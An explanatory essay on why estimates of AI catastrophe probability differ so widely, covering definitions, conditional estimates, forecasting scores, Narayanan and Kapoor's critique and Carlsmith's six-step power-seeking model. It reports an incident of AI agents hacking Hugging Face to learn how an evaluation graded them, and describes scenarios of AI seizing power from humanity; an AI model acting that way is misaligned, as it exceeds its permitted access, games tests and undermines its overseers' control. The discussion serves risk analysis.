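# Why the likelihood of future AI catastrophes is hard to estimate, and whether identifying a danger early makes it less likely

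## What the probability of an AI catastrophe refers to

An AI catastrophe is an event that AI systems cause or help to cause, and that kills a very large number of people or permanently ends human control over the future. Researchers, company heads and forecasters have estimated the probability of such an event, often called p(doom). Rules in the European Union and California now call on developers of the most advanced systems to assess risks of this kind. Published estimates differ by factors of a hundred or more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists estimates that include under 0.01%, from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, and 99.9%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

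Some of that spread reflects real disagreement about what AI will do, and some arises because people are answering different questions that seem to be the same. Nobody can estimate how likely an AI-caused catastrophe is by 2100 without first deciding which events count, which years count, and what people will do in the meantime to prevent the event. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes the probability as p_cat = P(C), where C is a particular catastrophe. Anyone who applies the formula must specify the event, the setting in which people deploy the AI, the time span, and the evidence and assumptions behind the number.

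### Which events count

Definitions of "catastrophe" differ widely in how much harm they require. California's Senate Bill 53, a law on advanced AI, concerns risks that could contribute to events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026). Grey and Segerie reserve "catastrophic" for harms that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population (about 800 million people) but from which civilisation could still recover. They use "existential" for extinction and for any loss after which humanity never regains its potential. A single bad industrial accident could meet the Californian threshold. Someone can therefore consistently believe that an AI disaster of that size is nearly certain by 2100 and that human extinction is very unlikely.

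Two estimates of catastrophe can be misleading to compare if they count different outcomes. The cosmologist Martin Rees estimated in 2003 that civilisation had a one-in-two chance of collapse. The philosopher Toby Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from all causes over the next hundred years at one in six. "We're estimating different things," Ord told Lofthouse (2020), in *WE'RE ALL PLAYING RUSSIAN ROULETTE*. Rees had counted any collapse, including one from which civilisation might recover, while Ord counted only collapses without recovery. Ord thought that Rees would put the chance of extinction below one in six. If Ord is right, Rees is the less pessimistic of the two on a shared definition, even though his published estimate is three times as high.

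*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people could permanently lose any meaningful say over their future through gradual institutional change, without the specified catastrophe ever happening. Such a loss would have no single date, and someone who expects it may give a low probability of "catastrophe" and still be very worried.

A definition has to specify what the probability applies to, such as one interaction or a year of use, as well as the size of the harm. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) illustrates this with a 40% chance of rain. The figure can mean that it rained on 40% of similar days in the past. It can also mean that it will rain for about 40% of the day, in which case the chance of some rain that day is close to 100%. AI products raise the same ambiguity. The chance that a given interaction causes harm is usually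 small, but the chance that at least one interaction causes harm during the year is much higher, because the chances accumulate across users and over time.

Suppose each interaction has a one-in-a-million chance of causing some particular harm, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such harm in n interactions is then 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^n.

| Interactions in a year | Expected number of harms | Chance of at least one |
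|---|---|---|
| 3,650 (one person, ten a day) | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | practically 100% |

A company can truthfully say that its product is harmless in all but one in a million interactions, even when the product is almost certain to harm at least one user.

The table is correct only if each interaction is a separate draw. Suppose instead that "one in a million" is the probability that the system has a certain flaw, and that the flaw, if present, would appear in every interaction. Then a billion interactions carry the same one-in-a-million risk as a single one, because repetition adds to the risk only when outcomes vary from one interaction to the next.

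Uncertainty can come from randomness or from lack of knowledge, and the second kind is called epistemic. A fair die lands on six in about a sixth of throws, and studying the die won't improve that prediction. Uncertainty about whether a die in a closed box is loaded is epistemic, because anyone who opens the box and tests the die can find out. Jackson and colleagues describe the uncertainty about catastrophic AI risks as deeply epistemic, since experts disagree about both how such events would unfold and what numbers to assign to each part. A 10% probability of AI catastrophe is therefore a measure of how strongly someone expects the event, given what that person knows, rather than a frequency like those in weather records.

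### Which years count

A longer period gives any danger more chances to occur. A constant yearly risk of 0.1% comes to about 1% over ten years, 7% by 2100 and 63% over a thousand years. The risk from a fast-changing technology is unlikely to stay constant, but a longer period still raises the total, so people who partly agree can end up on opposite sides because they have different periods in mind. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that even some sceptics of AI risk see a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years.

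Isaac King's 2024 essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists different meanings of "p(doom)". The term can mean the probability that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years, or within 80 to 200 years. It can also mean the probability that everyone dies shortly after somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work), assuming somebody does. King lists about ten other meanings and recommends dropping the term.

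### What people will do about it

Under the reading that assumes somebody builds such a system, the probability is conditional, meaning it is the probability of an event given that something else is true. For example, a driver's chance of dying in a given crash is lower if we assume the driver is wearing a seat belt.

Ord's own estimate for AI shows how conditional probabilities enter a headline figure. Ord explained to Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that there was about a 50% chance of somebody creating something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance, if that happened, of humanity losing control of its future. Multiplying the two gives the 10% that others quote:

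P(loss of control) = P(smarter-than-human AI) × P(loss of control, given smarter-than-human AI) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

(This calculation leaves out disasters caused by less capable systems.) A person who quotes 20% and a person who quotes 10% may therefore agree completely. Two people who both quote 10% may also hold very different views. One may think smarter-than-human AI is certain to arrive and has a one-in-ten chance of ending in disaster, while the other gives it a one-in-ten chance of arriving and thinks disaster is certain if it does. These two people would want a government to do very different things.

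The condition that matters most here is how people respond to the danger. A warning gives the probability of an event if nobody acts to prevent it, while a forecast also takes into account what people are likely to do. For example, a cracked bridge might have a 60% chance of collapsing within ten years if the council leaves it alone, and a 1% chance if the council repairs it. Someone who is 95% sure that the council will repair it should forecast about a 4% chance of collapse (0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 1%). Two engineers who draw the same conclusions from the same survey could therefore report 60% and 4%, one as a warning and the other as a forecast.

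Ord's figures in *The Precipice* are forecasts that allow for substantial efforts to reduce the risks. He wrote that assuming business as usual would have produced substantially higher numbers. Many other estimates don't state what response they assume, so the reader cannot tell whether a high number reflects a belief that the technology is dangerous or a belief that people will respond badly. Even a clearly labelled warning about what happens "if nobody acts" is ambiguous, because the phrase could mean that legislators pass no new laws, or that companies also stop the ordinary testing they do to keep their customers. The probability would differ between the two.

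Publishing a forecast of an AI catastrophe may change how likely the catastrophe is. If people respond by preventing it, the forecast becomes a self-defeating prediction.

### Stories and past cases

People estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by reasoning from accounts of how it could happen, from similar past events, or from both.

A pathway is a general causal route to catastrophe, such as AI help with making a biological weapon, or the loss of control over a system that pursues its own aims. A scenario is a detailed story of how events could unfold along a pathway. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, is a well-known scenario for the loss of control. In Grey and Segerie's summary, an invented company called OpenBrain finds signs that its most advanced system is pursuing its own goals. The story has two endings, which depend on how people respond.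 In one, the company's leadership votes 6–4 to keep using the system, with disastrous results. In the other, decision-makers pause development and humanity keeps control.

Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to picture but less likely to happen. If a scenario has ten steps, each 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a probability of about 11%. The pathway it illustrates can be far more likely, because it also includes versions in which the details differ or some steps never happen. Showing that one scenario is improbable is therefore only weak evidence that the pathway is improbable. A careful description of a pathway doesn't establish its probability either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* scores pathways on their structure and adds that no calibrated method converts those scores into p_cat. Doing so would require an explicit probabilistic model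 and evidence to support it.

Past cases help only after somebody has chosen a reference class, the set of past events similar enough to supply a base rate for a new one. An insurer pricing a policy for a 19-year-old who drives to work on a mountain road could use the accident rate of all drivers, of teenagers, or of that road, and would get a different price each time. With AI, the choice is wider and has larger consequences. If advanced AI is classed with new technologies, the base rate of human extinction is zero, because no past technology has ended humanity. But it could also be classed with more intelligent newcomers, and the record for the less intelligent party is poor. Ord argues that humans control their own future, unlike blackbirds and orangutans, because of something broadly like intelligence.

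### Systems that nobody has built yet

Engineers estimate the risk of a new bridge or aircraft from a known design and a long record of earlier failures. Most of that information is missing for the AI systems discussed here.

There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate how likely one is. Even a crude record helps with natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk of extinction had been 1% per century, the chance of surviving this long would have been about two in a billion, so the true risk must be far lower. Ord takes the record to support a figure under one in 2,000 per century. We can't make the same argument about a technology that doesn't exist yet. There are records of smaller harms, and Grey and Segerie note that the AI Incident Database holds over 1,000 cases of actual or near harm, but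 car crashes and biased hiring decisions are little help in estimating how often an AI system would escape control.

When an event has never happened, its estimated probability depends on the statistical method used. Gasiola and colleagues observe that a frequentist, who equates probability with observed frequency, may assign zero to an event absent from the data. A Bayesian starts from a prior, an initial guess that evidence then adjusts, and gets a number above zero. For example, after ten years without the event, a simple frequency count gives a probability of zero for next year, while Laplace's rule, a standard Bayesian formula that starts by treating every possible yearly rate as equally likely, gives one in twelve. That figure comes almost entirely from the starting assumption. Gasiola and colleagues also note that a developer could abuse the frequentist approach by collecting little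 data, finding few harms and then reporting a risk of zero.

The design of a future AI system is also unknown. Its training method, tools and abilities are still undecided, so nobody can inspect its parts. Jackson and colleagues write that analysts can specify and bound the ways a system may fail in nuclear power and aerospace, but not for general-purpose AI in open-ended settings, where new abilities bring new kinds of failure and an advance in the underlying methods can suddenly shift the probabilities.

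Jackson and colleagues treat an AI system's capabilities as a source of risk and not as the risk itself, because harm also depends on who uses the system, what they want and how well their targets can defend themselves. For a future system, none of this is known yet. The users might be a few vetted laboratories or anyone with a computer. The safeguards might stop most attempts at misuse or very few, and the institutions in charge might be competent regulators or companies that are rushing. Anyone estimating the risk by 2100 has to guess at each of these as well as at the technology.

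*Dark Speculation* (2025) distinguishes two degrees of ignorance. In the first, which the economist Frank Knight described in 1921, people can list the possible events but cannot assign them probabilities. A traveller in an unfamiliar country, for example, may know that trains are sometimes cancelled but not how often. In the second, which John Kay and Mervyn King call radical uncertainty, people cannot even conceive of all the relevant events. This makes probabilities even harder to estimate, because standard probability theory requires events that people can define and distinguish. Medicine took over a century to develop the vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems needed to count the harms of drugs.

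People who argue about AI risk often confuse the two remaining questions, which are whether anyone can estimate the risk well enough to rely on the number and whether identifying the danger makes it less likely. Answering one does not settle the other. Astronomers can track a large asteroid very precisely, but no known method could deflect one big enough to cause human extinction, as Wiblin and colleagues note. A laboratory that puts a lock on its freezer of dangerous viruses makes theft less likely, even though nobody there could say how likely it was before.

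## The view that these probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody can estimate the risk of human extinction from AI well enough for governments to act on the number. They don't object in principle to giving one-off events a probability, or to academics and companies making such forecasts.

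Narayanan and Kapoor point out that anyone can state a number. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, a reader would ask for evidence. A forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic with similar past cases, a theory of how the event comes about, or personal judgement backed by a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

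### Past cases and theory

In car insurance, choosing a different reference class might change an estimate by only about 20%. Choosing one for political events is harder. In 2015 no country had ever left the euro, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, noted that a Greek exit belonged to several broader classes, such as failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements and forced currency conversions.

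To estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction, people have tried reference classes such as the extinctions of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things forecasters don't know. They concede that forecasting other events differs only in degree, since no event has a single correct reference class.

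A good theory can let us estimate a probability without past cases. Someone who has never seen cards dealt can work out that the top card of a shuffled pack has a one-in-four chance of being a heart, because they know that a quarter of the cards are hearts. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI will need by assuming that it must perform about as many computations as a brain, and making further assumptions about how many that is. Even if these assumptions are right, they don't show whether people would keep control of the AI.

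The likelihood of a catastrophic asteroid impact is easier to estimate than that of an AI catastrophe, because past cases and theory support each other. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls as energy rises, so they can extend the trend to impacts larger than any they have seen. Data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics indicate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky with dust and make world agriculture collapse. Combining these results gives the frequency of impacts big enough to cause a global catastrophe.

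A large dataset is not enough to estimate extinction risk reliably without an understanding of the underlying physics. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, uses a list of over 13,000 terrorist attacks across 50 years. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the chance that an attack kills at least a given number of people falls in a straight line as that number rises. Extending the line to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years. But the data cover about three orders of magnitude in deaths, and the line would have to hold for another seven. A very slight downward bend would make the estimate at least a thousand times smaller. The slope also changed considerably during the 50 years.

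A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that asteroid risk has a natural baseline, the chance of an impact if nobody intervenes, whereas AI risk doesn't, because AI wouldn't exist without human activity. A forecaster can still state what response an estimate assumes, as Ord did, so the reader went too far in concluding that probabilities are useless here.

### Why judgements differ so much

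Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster has to guess. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which high estimates from AI experts and low ones from superforecasters (people selected for accurate short-term forecasts) differed by a factor of at least 100. The participants' written reasons were mostly speculation anyone might offer. One was that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

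titotal describes a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years at anything from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10, and suggests why such answers vary so much. People who guess the population of Tanzania can't be wrong by more than a factor of about 100,000, because they know it is neither a microstate nor larger than the biggest countries. A small probability has no such lower limit. The wording of the question also matters. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, the institute first gave examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and then asked for a "1-in-X" chance. The median fell to 1 in 30 million. At least one of these answers must be wrong by a factor of several hundred.

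Wanting to seem modest can also distort an estimate. In titotal's example, a man who knows little about volcanoes thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure that the Yellowstone supervolcano won't erupt in the next 50 years, so he puts the chance of an eruption at 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

Breaking an event into steps introduces a different error if forecasters treat the steps as independent. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages of the Republican nomination contest, which implied about a 2% chance of winning the nomination. Trump won. Silver's likely mistake was ignoring that a candidate who survives one stage is more likely to survive the next. Errors in separate steps also multiply, so final estimates can differ by many orders of magnitude.

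The remaining items on titotal's list are making up numbers when data are missing, ordinary biases such as overrating dangers familiar from films, and deference to well-known thinkers. If a well-known thinker says 5%, others may give similar estimates, and their agreement then looks like independent confirmation. titotal concludes that the estimates are more likely to confuse people than to inform them.

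### Whether a track record could settle it

We often trust people who can't explain their judgements if they have been right before, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at forecasting other events doesn't imply skill at forecasting AI extinction. Similarly, a forecaster with an excellent record on elections would persuade nobody by announcing that aliens would land this year. They also argue that a record can't be used to identify forecasters who exaggerate small risks, even if the events are otherwise comparable. This second argument depends on how forecasters are scored.

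The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so higher scores are better. Someone who gives rain a 70% chance scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 if it rains and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it stays dry. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The same rain forecast scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry.

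When an event does not happen, all small forecast probabilities receive nearly the same logarithmic score and nearly the same Brier score. For example, forecasts of 1% and one in a million differ by 0.01 on the logarithmic score and 0.0001 on the Brier score.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who each forecast many events and know their true probabilities, which are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G never reports less than 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor say that F, the better forecaster by construction, would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

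The numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different events. One of them may get more surprising outcomes by chance, and that luck averages out only over a vast number of forecasts. In a tournament, people usually answer the same questions. F and G would then get identical scores on the 99% of events where they report the same probability, so any difference in their scores would come from the remaining 1%.

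The number of forecasts needed is then much smaller. Write ε for G's lowest forecast, here 0.01. With the logarithmic score, an event whose true probability p is below ε changes F's lead over G as follows:

- If the event doesn't happen, F gains about ε − p.
- If the event happens, F loses ln(ε/p).

Averaged over all events, including the 99% where nothing changes, F's lead grows by about ε²/4 per forecast, and the variance of the change is also about ε²/4. After N forecasts, the expected lead is Nε²/4 and its standard deviation is √N × ε/2. A normally distributed quantity has a 95% chance of being above zero when its mean is 1.645 standard deviations above zero. So we need

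Nε²/4 = 1.645 × √N × ε/2, which gives N = (3.29/ε)² ≈ 108,000.

The same method works for the Brier score, where the mean is ε³/3 and the variance is ε⁴/3.

| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| F's average advantage per forecast | 0.000025 | 0.00000033 |
| Forecasts needed, different events (Narayanan and Kapoor) | about 100 million | about 1 trillion |
| Forecasts needed, different events (with constant factors) | about 2 billion | about 2 trillion |
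| Forecasts needed, same events | about 108,000 | about 81,000 |

The third row is higher than the second because Narayanan and Kapoor worked out how the number grows as ε shrinks (as 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁶) but left out the constants. The figures in the last row are approximate because only about five of the events with probabilities below 1% would happen in 108,000 forecasts, which makes the normal approximation crude.

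One person making a forecast a day would still need about 300 years to make a hundred thousand. But a tester who asked only about events with true probabilities below 1% would need about 1,100 questions, and larger exaggerations would show up sooner. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, but if 1% were right, the chance of that would be only about 5% (0.99^300). Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that overestimating rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable" is therefore too strong.

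Their argument about the missing reference class still holds. A test with several hundred rare events would have to include events such as industrial accidents and sudden resignations, so it would be informative about AI extinction only if people who exaggerate those risks also exaggerate this one. The long wait for outcomes is a smaller obstacle, because researchers can reward forecasters for predicting one another's answers. This method, called reciprocal scoring, worked as well as ordinary scoring in tests on subjects such as Covid-19 policy. However, it can reward forecasters who share a mistake, since they can still predict one another's answers very well.

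### Whether the estimates are too high

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates are too high as well as unreliable, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Averaging many forecasts doesn't help if the forecasters share a bias. This kind of selection affects some surveys. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* agreed that such a group is selected for high concern.

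*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The survey is good evidence against the theory that companies invented the danger to sell products, but weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect selection bias among academics too.

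Narayanan and Kapoor's other reason is that, under the logarithmic score, an unsure forecaster should report the high end of their range. The score imposes an infinite penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens, but almost no penalty for giving 1% to something that never happens.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk has a 60% chance of being one in a million and a 40% chance of being 5%. The best report under either score is the average, about 2%, even though the forecaster thinks the true risk is probably tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the median, one in a million, may be closer to what we mean by the forecaster's belief. But 2% is the forecaster's overall probability of extinction, which an insurer would use to set a price. Reporting it isn't an exaggeration, so this argument is weaker than the one about selection.

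Narayanan and Kapoor leave out most reasons why estimates might be too low, because they find those reasons less persuasive and think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. titotal does list biases that can make estimates too low, such as the tendency to expect the future to resemble the present.

### What governments must be able to justify

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on open models, which anyone can download and modify. The people who would lose from such a rule are entitled to an explanation, and a guess doesn't provide one. Policies that restrict nobody need less justification. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, contrasts requiring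 licences to develop certain models with spending more public money on defences against AI risks.

Errors in a probability matter most when someone multiplies it by a very large loss. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) is unsure how worried to be, but reasons that if mathematicians could lower the probability by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. Narayanan and Kapoor object to such calculations. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk appears to justify halting AI development, so a government that acts on an estimate of 1% when the true risk is 0.01% could make an enormous mistake. If the calculation also includes everyone who might ever be born, even a tiny probability seems to justify almost any sacrifice.

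People also can't always communicate their concern clearly with a number. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar demand for evidence when he vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, arguing that policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science", as *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) recounts. Applied strictly, that standard would allow no rule against a catastrophe until one had happened. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late, and they favour policies that help whether the risk is large or negligible, such as incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and early warning systems.

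### Replies

Several readers replied that if nobody can tell whether the risk is 10% or one in a million, nobody can be confident that it is low. One gave the example of learning from a reliable source that aliens would arrive in 20 years. We would have no past cases and little theory to go on, but preparing would still be sensible.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. Their reason, given in *AI as Normal Technology*, is that restrictions leave powerful AI under the control of few people or organizations, so a single leak or failed safeguard does more damage. They may be right, but their prediction is about an unprecedented situation and has no better reference class than the forecasts they reject. Their rule about the burden of proof doesn't solve this problem, because people who could die in an AI catastrophe also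 face a risk that nobody has justified to them.

A related reply is that a government that refuses to state a probability still acts as if it had one. Suppose a rule would cost $10 billion and halve the chance of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. Judged on cost alone, the rule is worth adopting if the chance of the disaster is above 0.2%. A government that rejects it may think the risk is lower, doubt that the rule would work, or think it unfair, so we can't infer an exact probability from its decision. But officials who think the rule is fair and effective, and who care about the cost, can't consistently reject it while believing the risk is 5%.

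A product manager at Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, defended assigning probabilities to rare and unprecedented events on the grounds that people make claims about the future anyway, and words such as "unlikely" mean different things to different people. On Metaculus, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% on January 28 and 70% on February 11. Russia invaded on February 24. In the same months, *Foreign Policy* and Al Jazeera published articles predicting that it wouldn't. This is good evidence that forecasts of an unusual event can be useful. But Russia had used force against its neighbours before, its troops were visible, and the outcome was known within eleven weeks, and none of these conditions has a parallel in human extinction caused by AI.

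The manager also imagined a sceptic who gives a one-in-a-million chance to extinction from AI and a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. After such an attack, the sceptic would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of an attack followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction already comes to one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. The error supports the manager's case, since nobody could have found it if the sceptic had only said "very unlikely".

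The manager's last argument was that short-term forecasts can show who understands AI better, and that someone repeatedly surprised by AI progress deserves less trust about its dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they support forecasting AI's abilities and economic effects. But they disagree with the manager about whether success at those forecasts is evidence that someone can estimate the risk of extinction.

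### What the authors have revised

Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their minds about some AI risks since 2024, but not about the probabilities. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they repeated that AI risk probabilities lack "meaningful epistemic foundations". Later that year, in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) found policies that they and the *AI 2027* team could both support, despite very different forecasts. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that precautionary restrictions are sometimes warranted, but said that they need a stronger justification than other rules.

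The argument became topical again in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) objected that the percentage sounds scientific but has no data behind it. *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (The News International, 2026) reported that Narayanan and Kapoor published a long essay that September but did not respond directly to the figure.

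*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) followed several cases of AI agents escaping their developers' control, including one in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity, and now call for urgent action there even though they aren't certain that attackers will gain the advantage. By the Metaculus manager's standard, these surprises count against their understanding of AI, but it is hard to say how much because they attached no probabilities to their 2025 predictions.

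## The view that the risk should be quantified all the same

People who want to quantify the risk of an AI catastrophe generally accept that the numbers will be rough, but think they are still clearer than phrases such as "significant risk". In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives this reason for publishing an estimate that he calls unstable and asks readers to hold lightly. He splits one pathway to catastrophe into steps and estimates how likely each one is. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Andrew Lohn proposes asking experts how much they don't know and reporting that separately.

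### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith estimates the chance that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He focuses on what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware). These outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they have an accurate picture of what gaining power would achieve. Since power helps with most objectives, such a system could have a reason to seek it even if nobody intended that. Carlsmith contrasts a power-seeking system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't work against the people cleaning it.

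| What happens by 2070 | Probability, given the rows above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
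| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying them is valid even if the steps affect one another, because P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A). The total is therefore

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

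Halving any one of the six figures halves the total. For example, if the chance that the damage grows into a loss of power for all humanity is 20% instead of 40%, the total falls to 2.6%. Raising each of the first five figures by between 6 and 12 percentage points is enough to double the total. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the steps, he got totals from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

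In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, apparently without publishing new figures for the steps. Companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so it is much less doubtful than in 2021 that people can build such systems and will want to. Treating both as certain and keeping Carlsmith's other four figures gives an estimate of 9.9%.

### The human response inside the 5%

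Carlsmith's 5% is a forecast rather than a warning, because three of his figures already allow for what people will do:

- The 40% for the difficulty of building safe systems allows for decades of research, for tests that reveal problems before release, and for companies' fear of regulation, lawsuits and public anger.
- The 65% for a trillion dollars of damage allows for people learning from smaller accidents, which Carlsmith expects to come first. It also reflects how strongly everyone involved would want to avoid such an expensive mistake. (He gives the cost of the Chernobyl disaster as about $770 billion.)
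- The 40% for humanity losing power allows for the world finally acting together after damage on that scale.

A reader who lowers the 5% on the grounds that people would surely do something is counting the same response twice.

Carlsmith doesn't say how much each figure depends on the response he expects, so nobody can work out what the risk would be without it. Suppose there is a two-in-three chance of a determined worldwide response after the trillion-dollar damage, and that humanity's chance of losing power is 20% with that response and 80% without it. The weighted average is Carlsmith's 40%. On these assumptions, the total risk would be 2.6% if the response were certain to come and 10.3% if it were certain not to. But someone who thinks a response would make no difference could also give 40%, so the published figure is compatible with either belief about whether acting on the danger helps.

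### Whether forecasters allow for dependence between steps

The multiplication is correct only if each number really is conditional on the earlier steps, and people find such probabilities hard to judge. Consider a student who must pass six exams. Half of all students are well prepared and pass each exam with a probability of 90%, while the other half pass each with a probability of 10%. A teacher who doesn't know which kind of student this is should give each exam, taken alone, a 50% chance. Multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. The true chance of passing all six is about 27%:

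0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 0.27

The teacher's mistake is to ignore that each pass is evidence about how well prepared the student is. A student who has passed the first exam is probably well prepared, so the chance of passing the second is 82%. Nate Silver probably made the same mistake when he estimated Trump's chances in 2015.

The steps in Carlsmith's argument may be linked in a similar way. If developers fail to make their systems safe before release, that is some evidence that they would also struggle to stop them afterwards. A forecaster has to estimate the probability of the later step in a world where the earlier efforts have failed, and Carlsmith concedes that people may not imagine such a world well enough.

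Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, write that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence between events. They recommend working out how events cause one another before assigning numbers to the causal links. One tool for this is a Bayesian network, a diagram that gives each event a separate probability for every combination of its direct causes. In the exam example, preparation would be a cause of all six results, and the network would give the correct 27%.

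However, somebody still has to supply the numbers. Touzet and colleagues note that there is little historical data on AI. Developers can't make up for this by inspecting an AI system, because they train it on data instead of designing each part. Its behaviour in a laboratory also may not carry over to other settings. With a Bayesian network, the teacher would no longer treat the six exams as unrelated, but would still need to know what share of students are well prepared.

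### Whether long chains give totals that are too low

Many people are reluctant to give probabilities close to 100%. Suppose each of six steps has a true probability of 99%, so the whole chain has a probability of 94%. A forecaster who never goes above 90% would get at most 53%, and adding more steps would lower the total further. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of error, together with the failure to account for dependence between steps, the multiple stage fallacy.

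Carlsmith checked for the problem by rewriting his argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%. Multiplied together, these again gave about 5%. He admits this is weak evidence, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six steps. He also replies that asking a single question can hide how many separate things have to go wrong.

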